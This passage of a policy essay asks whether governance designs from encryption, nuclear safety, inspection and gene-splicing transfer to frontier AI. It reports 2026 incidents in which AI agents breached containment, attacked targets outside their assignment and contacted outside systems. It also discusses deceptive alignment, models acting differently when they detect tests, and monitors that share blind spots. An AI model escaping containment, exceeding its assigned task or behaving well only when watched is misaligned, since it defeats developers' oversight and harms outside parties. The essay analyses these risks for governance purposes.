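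By 7 August OpenAI had tightened its internal controls and paused any work on Astra that did not meet them. It also suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

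These measures did not end the problem. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused nearly all other work that let its most capable models use tools. The UK's AI Security Institute had meanwhile tested an early version of Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation without safeguards exaggerates what customers would see, but it resembles the conditions in which developers test their models.

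In Anthropic's breaches, staff did not apply their own safeguard properly, but the same mistake with a model from 2023 would probably have harmed nobody, since that model could not have broken into a real company. Testers could get by with loose boundaries while models were weak. OpenAI's case is a clearer example of technology outpacing a rule, because its agents defeated barriers that the company was relying on. If the assumption failed in April 2026, when Anthropic's first breach occurred, the lag was about four months. OpenAI changed its controls less than four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and needed to change them again six weeks later.

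The law was less prepared than the companies. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market, so incidents like these may fall outside it. If he is right, this part of the Act was mistaken from the start, because its drafters assumed the danger would come after release. Even so, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026). A panel of independent scientists, which the Commission had appointed only in June, helped the office.

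### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked a catastrophe.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, Anthropic instead publishes safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports on its models. The policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

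Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. It added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level, that governments had not passed the laws it had hoped for, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

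Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told *Time* magazine that he welcomed the emphasis on openness. But he worried that without fixed triggers the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment when anyone would raise the alarm. A more basic objection is that the new policy lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is exactly when a developer is most tempted to skip safeguards.

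Anthropic's argument about a unilateral pause is plausible, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when the company already had strong competitors and no law obliged them to stop if it did. Its early promise may still have been worthwhile, because other developers soon published similar frameworks. They copied the format more readily than they agreed to accept a competitive disadvantage. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

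The promise was therefore mistaken from the start rather than overtaken by technology, because it relied on an assumption about what competitors and governments would do, and no technical change made that assumption false. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the promise before withdrawing it. If OpenAI's revision made it clear that rivals would not match the promise, Anthropic took ten months from then to change its policy. It could have kept an unconditional promise for the few most dangerous capabilities and relaxed the rest.

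OpenAI's framework had a different problem. It required the strictest safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not assigned any model to that level when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In April 2025 it was reasonable to assume that weaker models were safe to develop and test under lighter rules, but by July 2026 technology had outpaced that assumption. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the planned changes about five weeks later, on 18 August.

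That autumn's events are some evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety after all. OpenAI interrupted its training more than once, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together, but the company adopted only one of his three proposals on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside it. These were real sacrifices for companies competing this closely, but OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked someone, whereas a promise to pause is supposed to take effect before that happens. It also decided for itself when to start again. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September would not have changed this, because it is voluntary and no court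 can enforce it.

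## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that an international body like the IAEA should oversee AI. Other people have called for a pause in some AI research, much as biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. The reasoning behind such proposals usually goes like this:

1. A past design worked because of certain features of its domain.
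2. AI shares those features.
3. So the design should work for AI.

Feakins and colleagues set out a similar argument that AI developers should write safety cases, because safety-critical industries have used them and the techniques also suit AI. They add that the argument fails if developers adopt the name without the techniques.

It is often hard to tell why a past rule worked, because we can't see what would have happened without it. The strict early guidelines on gene-splicing turned out well, perhaps because the containment was good, or perhaps because most of the experiments had never been dangerous. If a rule relied on a feature that AI lacks, it may still work for AI for some other reason, but its past success is no longer a reason to expect that. A rule that failed because of a feature AI shares will probably fail again.

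### Five features

The designs from encryption, reactors and weapons inspection each relied on at least one of five features: slow change, a physical bottleneck, faults that do not adapt, harm that leaves time for a second response, and agreement about the danger.

British regulators can review a reactor every ten years because its parts age slowly, but AI changes much faster. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on export controls for AI, cites a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on models that attacked a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. In March 2026 no public model could finish it. That July, British and American government testers reported that the strongest models finished a similar 32-step attack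 six or seven times in ten.

Training a leading AI model requires a great many advanced chips, just as making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They also say the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading models. But this bottleneck applies only to training. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it.

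Reactor engineers can treat many faults as random events and estimate how often they happen, because a cracked pipe does not search for the weakest part of the containment wall. AI agents try one route after another until something works. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face had "gone rogue". They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and argue that a system given a goal will reach it by whatever route exists. They may be right about who was responsible, but engineers still face agents that will probe the whole barrier and find its weak point. In this respect, AI is closer to encryption and weapons inspection, where designers expected an opponent, than to reactor safety.

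Whether people get a second chance depends partly on who holds the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some extra training. A second chance also depends on the kind of harm, since a company can rebuild a hacked network from backups but nobody can recall an engineered disease that has begun to spread.

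Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI has caused no comparable disaster. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich finds it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

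People agree only partly about AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a dispute in July 2026 between two sides that both accepted that AI can attack computers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others declared that defenders need openly released models as capable as those the attackers use. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington about Chinese models.

### Four technologies and a moving target

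Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules, and because they differ from one another in useful ways. He rated each of them on four characteristics:

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
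| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings describe a particular period. The internet posed no obvious danger to human safety when it began, and the ratings for genetic engineering reflect policy around the time of the Asilomar meeting in 1975.

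Vermeer thought that which of the four technologies AI most resembles would depend on how AI developed. He thought something like the nuclear system might suit AI that poses serious risks, is expensive to build and needs physical parts that officials can monitor. If the risks are minimal, he thought governments could leave most of the work to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, he warned against repeating the encryption controls and preferred the geneticists' approach of relying on shared norms and trusted scientific bodies.

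By 2026, whether an AI model belonged in Vermeer's nuclear category or his cheap and dangerous one depended on its age. Woodward and Rogoyski report that training a new leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but estimate that a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023 could be matched for less than ten million three years later. A dangerous capability may therefore start in the nuclear category, where only a few companies with huge computing clusters can produce it, and become cheap within a few years. Nuclear-style controls could still be worth having during those years, provided that governments use the time to prepare for the capability becoming cheap.

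Vermeer also doubted that a pause in AI research could succeed without agreement about the risks. When a letter called for one in 2023, developers ignored it, including many who had signed it. He accepted that an alarming incident might change this. The 2026 breaches were a partial test of his view, since OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work, though each set its own terms.

### What an imperfect analogy can teach

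*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, and others look at rivalry between states, international institutions, or safety regulation within one country. Critics often dismiss such comparisons because AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, and that even the differences between the two technologies can be instructive.

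She gives three examples of this. First, concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people describe how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. Second, nuclear history offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead may meet the same response. Third, equally ambitious ideas for AI are easier to discuss because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy.

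Hatz is right that a difference can be informative. When researchers asked why an IAEA-style inspectorate would struggle with AI, many concluded that inspectors should watch chips, which are easier to count than software. But they could reach this conclusion only because they knew that the IAEA's work depends on measuring a physical material. An analogy that only helps people imagine more options is weaker support, because the Baruch Plan shows that people can seriously propose international control and still fail to achieve it. Because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, her review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but not of how often it leads them to the right answer.

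The most common objection to the analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, used for almost everything. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison is conceptually flawed for this reason. Klyman and Piliero argue that inspectors have a fairly clear line to watch in the nuclear case, because a power station can run without enriching uranium to weapons grade, but that no such line separates an AI system that helps chemists find drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich answers that the nuclear line was never so clear, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where it lay.

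The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is strong against any rule that has to separate good uses from bad ones. It matters much less for a rule about investigating accidents or keeping a dangerous test away from the internet, which can apply whatever the system is for. Encryption and fast computers were also general-purpose, so not all the technologies in the earlier cases were as specialised as a bomb.

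A harder objection is that people can choose a historical case to suit the conclusion they want. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* describes a "dazzling range" of comparisons in use, and Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 12 participants received historical cases on machines that replaced workers, on electricity and economic growth, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. They went on to discuss monopoly in the AI industry and how to share its benefits. They would probably have discussed different issues if the cases had been Chernobyl and the Morris worm.

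*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data, but says it is not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The disclaimer is fair, though readers may remember the comparison better.

Export-grade encryption, the Three Mile Island accident and Iraq's hidden calutrons are famous because something went wrong. They can show how a rule falls behind, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require studying a large sample of rules without knowing in advance which had failed.

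### Controls on models and chips

Woodward and Rogoyski say that the encryption controls of the 1990s failed because software is easy to copy, and that openly released AI models raise the same problem. The controls did not fail completely, since they probably delayed strong encryption among ordinary users for several years. But they did little to stop determined users, who are a bigger problem for AI controls. An intelligence agency benefits if most foreigners use weak encryption, even if some do not, whereas one determined person may be enough to defeat a government's attempt to keep a model from helping anyone make a weapon.

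The encryption precedent applies most directly to open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers, or weights, that make them work. Once people have downloaded the weights, a government cannot use an export rule to get them back. Vermeer adds that American free-speech law made it doubtful that the government could restrict publishing encryption software, and that governments may face similar difficulties with open-weight models.

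A hosted model, by contrast, runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even one working in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

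On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule for the more specialised model. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. No official in the 1990s could have switched off every copy of a web browser for nearly three weeks. But in both cases a rule aimed at foreigners also affected Americans, who had to use weaker encryption in the 1990s and lost access to the models in 2026.

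This kind of control may weaken each time a government uses it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe and China built their own satellite systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. In June 2026, France's president warned that European governments could not build on AI models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without leading AI companies to keep copies of open-weight models as a fallback. Developers would have no control over those copies.

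Businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their work had to stop mid-task. Cryptographic agility carries over well here. If a hospital or a bank can replace one model with another without rebuilding its systems, a developer can withdraw a dangerous model with less damage, and officials will feel less pressure to leave it running.

The 1995 Stanford study of computer exports offers a way to judge whether such controls are still worthwhile. It compared the most powerful computers that officials could not realistically control with the least powerful ones that important military work required. For AI, the best open-weight model marks what governments can no longer control. In July 2026 that was probably Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at least for cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of a joint assessment by British and American government testers:

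| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws it could exploit to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company networks fully broken into | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

On these figures, the closed models still had abilities worth controlling. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap may differ in ordinary use, and ten attempts at breaking into a network is a small sample. But Kimi K3 completed the attack once, so restrictions on closed models could no longer keep this ability from everyone.

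Chips are easier to control than either kind of model because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. American limits on computer exports failed partly because buyers could link many weak machines into a powerful one. A company training a leading model needs an enormous cluster anyway, so officials can look for large purchases and large power supplies instead of rating individual machines. Some old problems remain. Klyman and Piliero say the chipmaker Nvidia has repeatedly got around American export limits. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

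### Can reviews keep up?

A scheduled review works if officials can finish each revision before the technology has moved too far. The compute used in the largest training runs grows by about five times a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6. With *T* years between reviews and *L* years to make each change, a threshold therefore drifts by a factor of up to 5^(*T* + *L*). To keep that factor below ten, officials need

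*T* + *L* < log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43 years,

or about 17 months for the interval and the delay together. An annual review would leave five months to agree on a new number and bring it into force. A review every five years, like the one for American air-quality standards, could not work even if officials changed the number overnight.

This conclusion does not depend much on the exact growth rate. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth may be slowing as developers run short of power and money. If it fell to threefold a year, officials would have about 25 months, still less time than many laws take. By July 2026, the EU's threshold had not changed for 31 months. At fivefold growth a year, it would by then have been out of date by a factor of more than 60.

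Officials can act fast when they want to. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect within days, but the department published no criteria for it and at first made no exception for allies. A better arrangement would resemble the gene-splicing guidelines, which a science agency could amend without returning to Congress. A legislature could set an AI threshold's purpose and review dates, then let an agency change the threshold's value within a few months under published criteria.

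The agency would also have to settle whether to raise or lower the compute threshold before a review began. Otherwise, the review would be too slow to help. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular ability would have to fall to a tenth of its original value in about 27 months.

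### Safety cases without the engineering

AI developers have started to adopt safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of this work leaves out the engineering that made safety cases useful. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions about it from the first drawings. Before it enters service, they fire birds at its engines, and the results support a safety argument they began years earlier. Many AI safety cases instead begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, fails to find a dangerous ability, and concludes that it is safe to release.

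They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template includes the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, then lists test results as evidence without explaining how they support it. The main advantage of safety cases is that each operator has to think about its own system, and another proposal would remove this advantage by turning successful cases into fixed standards.

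Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that starts from the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe and works down to particular dangers. One is that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but pursues others. For each danger, the developer would show what it did during training, before release and afterwards. For weapons, it might describe how it tried to limit what the model learned about them, which safeguards it added later, and what risk remained.

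Feakins and colleagues' criticism of the timing is convincing. The breaches of 2026 happened during tests, before release, so a safety case that began at release would have come too late. But their alternative assumes that developers can trace behaviour back to design decisions, as aircraft engineers usually can. AI developers set billions of parameters through training and often cannot say which choice produced which behaviour. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the mathematical methods used in safety engineering will not work well on such systems.

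They illustrate how a developer might reduce the risk of deception with an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model to take fewer covert actions. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, so anyone using the result in a safety case would have to show that the improvement was not partly a response to being tested.

Safety engineers usually rate a risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would seem infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would look unacceptable. They think a British principle eases this problem, because it requires engineers to reduce risk only until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Companies and regulators would still have to decide where that point lies, since no safety-case method can determine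 it.

### Layers with the same blind spots

An AI developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, use a second model to check its answers, and use a third to monitor for suspicious activity. This resembles defence in depth, but how much it helps depends on whether the models fail in the same cases.

Suppose that the first model and the checking model each miss one harmful request in 100, and that half of each model's misses have a shared cause. Adding the checking model then only halves the risk, because about one harmful request in 200 still gets past both. If their misses were independent, one in 10,000 would get past both.

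Models from the same developer may well share blind spots, because they were trained in similar ways on much of the same text. An attacker who finds wording that fools one model will try it on the others. The developer can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against each layer separately and then against all of them together. This may still underestimate the overlap, because a fixed set of test attacks can miss shared weaknesses that real attackers would look for.

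Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A developer can keep a model on a machine with no route to the internet, give it only the passwords it needs, and require a person to approve any irreversible step. These measures don't depend on another model's judgement. But in the attack on Hugging Face, the same agents got past two different barriers. A system that is actively looking for a way through can itself cause both barriers to fail. Defence in depth still carries over to AI, but developers cannot assume that two different barriers will fail independently.

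### Learning from incidents

Investigating accidents made flying safer. This remedy depends less than most on predicting what will go wrong, but it needs people to report what happened. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two American information-sharing schemes. In aviation, companies send their reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates them without names. Companies have less to fear from sharing a mistake when competitors and regulators can't link it to them, and the scheme improved airline safety. A government programme for sharing information about cyber threats also attracted many companies, but few sent anything useful.

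Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Dozens of airlines might report a faulty sensor, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers would immediately know who wrote a report about a thousand cooperating agents. Legal protection for honest reports would probably work better than trying to keep them anonymous.

Aviation also has the advantage that people notice a crash. OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the agents had broken into a company with poorer records, perhaps nobody would have investigated. One work in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would stop a company from deciding afterwards that an awkward event did not count, but it would not help with events nobody noticed.

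Investigation can work for AI if developers keep detailed logs and someone independent has the right to see them. Klyman and Piliero suggest an international version based on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required each side to give warning of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could likewise tell each other about serious AI incidents or the start of very large training runs. Neither measure helps if people cannot recover from the first serious incident.

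### A general clause that needs a finder

The EU already supplements its compute threshold with a general clause. The European Commission can treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or effects are equivalent to those of models above it. Kierans and colleagues list the criteria from an annex to the AI Act, which include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

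This clause could cover a small but dangerous model, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention covered a nerve agent that was not on its lists. But it is weaker than the Convention in two ways. The Convention's rule depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, whereas an AI model can cause harm that nobody intended, so a general clause for AI has to refer to abilities and effects. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what combination of abilities and effects would lead the Commission to act. The test based on business users also misses a model that a developer uses only internally, even though such a model may be dangerous.

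The clause therefore transfers well as law, but someone still has to find the models it should cover. Chemical weapons inspectors can in principle demand to see an undeclared site, and the Commission would need a similar way to learn about unreleased models.

### An IAEA for AI

AI leaders mention the nuclear inspectorate more often than any other model, and the system it belongs to has had real success. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

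An AI inspectorate would do best to count chips, as inspectors count nuclear material. According to some of the works in Hatz's review, this could make checks on AI about as manageable as checks on nuclear weapons, if governments prepare the methods in advance. According to others, chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect. Inspectors may discover a secret enrichment plant by wiping a wall for uranium particles, but chips leave no such trace.

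The amount of compute that matters also keeps changing. A bomb takes roughly as much plutonium today as it did decades ago, so the IAEA can build its accounts around a fairly stable quantity. But if better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given AI ability every eight months, a task that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 4,400 of the same chips in three years. Inspectors could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips, but a cluster of 4,400 might be in an ordinary data centre.

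Copying the IAEA would also put the inspectors in the wrong places. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards from countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept checks on only some of their facilities. With AI, the most dangerous work happens in the United States and China, which correspond to the nuclear powers. An AI inspectorate would first have to persuade them to accept checks that the nuclear powers never accepted. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China may come to see AI in a similar way, but the IAEA's history doesn't show how to bring that about.

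### A reactor that recognises inspectors

All these repairs face another problem that older technologies did not pose. Suppose a reactor's emergency pump always starts when inspectors are present but fails one time in ten when they are away. Nobody designed it this way; its control software learned the behavior from years of records in which a failed inspection led to a long shutdown. The inspectors start the pump 300 times and it never fails. That would be good evidence that an ordinary pump fails less than once in 100 starts, but here it shows only how the pump behaves during inspections.

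The reactor can mislead the inspectors even if it doesn't recognise every test. If it recognises four tests out of five, the pump will fail in about one test in 50, and the inspectors will underestimate the danger fivefold. If it recognises 99 in 100, they will see about one failure in 1,000 tests. Testing becomes less informative as the reactor gets better at recognising tests. AI models already show a weaker form of this behaviour. In OpenAI and Apollo's experiment, covert actions were more common when a model's reasoning included a statement that it was not in a test.

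Counting still works in the thought experiment, because the reactor cannot alter its supplier's records of how much fuel the plant bought. Similarly, a model should not be able to alter a chipmaker's sales records or a power company's meter. An inspectorate that counts chips would therefore still work, and so would a scheduled review of a compute threshold, provided that the figures come from outside the developer's own computers. A review that relies on test scores would not work, and neither would an inspectorate that visits a laboratory to question the model.

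A strong containment wall also works if engineers design it on the assumption that the pump will never start. For AI, this means designing each test as if the model will try to escape, much as internet engineers learned to assume a hostile network. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, which any organisation can improve without owning a leading model. But containment that is strong enough for this year's model may fail with next year's, so engineers have to test it again before each new model.

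The safety case remains valid only if its author replaces the claim that the pump is reliable, which now rests on worthless tests, with the claim that nobody outside will be hurt even if the pump never starts. That claim rests on the wall, which engineers can examine however the reactor behaves during tests. AI developers who cannot rule out that a model behaves differently under test would likewise have to base their case on what the model can reach and who can stop it. That argument is hard to make for a model that millions of people use through the internet, because its usefulness depends on how much it can reach.

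Investigators can still learn from an accident if the reactor cannot alter its instruments' records. AI developers would likewise need to store their logs on separate systems that the model cannot change. A general clause also remains valid, since the law can forbid a dangerous reactor however well it performs when visitors are present. But officials would struggle to prove that a reactor was dangerous before an accident, so the clause would mostly help them afterwards.

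If the pump always starts when someone is watching, the plant's owner could also keep it working by monitoring it constantly. AI developers can do something similar by checking everything a model does in ordinary use, which would then look no different from a test. No group of people could read that much, so the developer would have to give most of the work to another model. If that model also behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, the developer can't rely on its checks unless something monitors it too.
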